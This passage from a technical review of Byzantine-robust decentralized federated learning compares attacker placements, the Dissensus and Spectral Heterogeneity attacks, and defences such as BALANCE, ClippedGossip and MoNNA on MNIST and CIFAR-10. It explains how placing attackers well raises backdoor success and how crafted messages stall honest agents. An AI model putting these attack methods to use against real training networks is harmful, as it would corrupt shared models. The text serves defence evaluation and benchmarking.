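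They tested the placements with 50 agents, five of them Byzantine, using plain averaging on IID MNIST data for 30 rounds. The accuracy attack shifted all the attackers' models in the same direction, each by a fixed multiple of its norm at the start of the attack. The table gives means over five seeds for four of their six graphs.

| Graph | Accuracy lost: random placement | Most-linked agents | Exposure search | Backdoor success: random placement | Most-linked agents | Exposure search |
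|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups of five, joined in a ring | 18.2 points | 18.4 | 21.2 | 38.6% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| A few hubs with many links | 14.1 points | 19.6 | 20.5 | 19.7% | 49.6% | 59.5% |
| Dense core of 10, sparse edge of 40 | 13.1 points | 19.3 | 20.8 | 17.0% | 50.4% | 60.6% |
| Links only between nearby agents | 15.2 points | 15.3 | 20.6 | 32.3% | 29.3% | 48.9% |

Choosing the agents with the most links works well on graphs with hubs or a dense core, but no better than choosing at random on the other two graphs. Placement also affects backdoors much more than accuracy. On the graph with a dense core, the search more than triples the backdoor's success.

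They then re-tested BALANCE, a defence in which each agent averages only the neighbours' models that are close enough to its own. The network had 20 agents, four of them Byzantine. With the attackers placed as in the original evaluation of BALANCE, a backdoor succeeded on 39.2% of triggered inputs in a random graph and 16.0% in a ring. Moving the four attackers to the positions found by the search raised these figures to 99.8% and 82.4%. The original result therefore depended largely on where the attackers were placed.

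However, exposure does not measure whether the attackers disconnect honest agents from each other. In the seven-agent network, M splits the network and A1 does not, yet Φ over 30 rounds is only 7% higher for M (4.13 versus 3.86). The split hardly matters in these experiments because agents with IID data lose little when cut off. When each cluster has different data, a designer should also test the placement that leaves the honest graph least connected.

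The worst placement of attackers is the right test if an attacker knows the graph and can choose which nodes to compromise. For ordinary faults, several random placements are more realistic. A benchmark can report both, and it should publish the graph with the attackers marked.

### Sending different messages to different neighbours

Attacks designed for systems with a central server usually start from the mean of all honest updates. In a sparse network, that mean can be far from any particular agent's model, so a malicious vector built from it is easy to reject. Gaucher and colleagues instead start from the model of the agent under attack and search separately for the most damaging attack strength against each honest agent. They warn that a trimming rule may remove every message from a badly designed attack, making the run equivalent to one without attackers.

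He et al. designed an attack called Dissensus to stop honest agents from agreeing. The attacker sends each agent it is connected to a vector that cancels the influence of that agent's honest neighbours. Suppose an agent holds 0, its two honest neighbours hold 4 and 8, and it gives each of them and the attacker a weight of 1/4. The honest neighbours alone would move it to 3. If the attacker sends −12, the weighted average is 0 and the agent doesn't move.

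The Dissensus attack is planned only one round ahead. Gaucher and colleagues proposed Spectral Heterogeneity, an attack that finds the two most loosely connected parts of the honest graph and pushes them in opposite directions. On MNIST with the two clusters of 13, it did more damage than Dissensus or ALIE to three of the four defences they tested, including ClippedGossip. Their own clipping rule held up well, though these training runs used a single seed. On CIFAR-10, they found that changes in training loss under Dissensus and Spectral Heterogeneity did not always show up in test accuracy, so both are worth recording.

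In a complete network, the agents can prevent conflicting messages by agreeing on what everyone sent. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025) uses an agreement protocol to extend its results from a server to a peer-to-peer network. All honest agents apply the same deterministic rule to the same vectors, so the disagreement between their outputs is zero.

*Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) also relies on agreement and tests networks of 4 to 13 agents. Its method needs at least 3f + 1 agents to tolerate f attackers. With four agents and one attacker, any two groups of three share at least two agents, at least one of whom is honest and can expose a conflicting message. A benchmark of such a method should count the time spent on messages as well as training time. He et al. point out that agreement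 protocols are not available when many agents have no direct link, so sparse networks still need tests with conflicting messages.

### Two opposite results for ClippedGossip

He and colleagues found that ClippedGossip performed best throughout their tests on small networks with uneven MNIST data. In *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) tested the method under its earlier name, self-centered clipping. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, under the IPM and sign-flipping attacks.

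Farhadkhani and colleagues used a complete network of 16 agents, three of them Byzantine, with mildly uneven data and five seeds. Because messages could arrive late, each agent proceeded after receiving 12. The simulation always delivered the three malicious messages first, then nine from a random selection of the 12 other honest agents. Agents therefore averaged different sets of models, which drives their own models apart. Their method, MoNNA, combines momentum with a version of nearest-neighbour mixing that drops the f received models farthest from the agent's own. MoNNA almost matched attack-free training under all four attacks.

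The two networks differed in how many honest agents the attackers could reach directly. He et al. attached two attackers to two randomly chosen agents in networks of nine or ten honest agents, so most honest agents received no messages directly from an attacker. In the complete network, every honest agent received messages from all three attackers. The data set, the momentum and the choice of clipping radius also differed, so the results do not conflict. Neither result supports a general ranking.

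Two older methods, BRIDGE and LEARN, scored around 10% under all four attacks in the same experiment. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that the original evaluation of BRIDGE used only random vectors as an attack, and LEARN's used no attack. They ran both methods without momentum, as originally designed, but gave it to MoNNA and ClippedGossip, so momentum may explain part of the gap. Running BRIDGE with momentum would have shown how much. Gaucher and colleagues took this approach in their own comparison, adding momentum to a rival method that lacked it.

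### Software and changing links

The library of González and colleagues is less suited to testing networks without a central server, because its training framework has a server class that aggregates the updates and sends out the result. The code of Farhadkhani and colleagues is a better starting point. Gaucher and colleagues added sparse graphs to it, along with attacks that send each neighbour a different vector.

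Links can also change during training, for instance between moving devices. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) simulates this with attackers who also lie about the network's links. The honest agents' mean accuracy over the last five of 20 rounds differed by at most 0.07 between the simulation and a real distributed run with ten agents. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, that is up to seven percentage points, so a smaller difference between two defences in the simulation might not hold on real machines.
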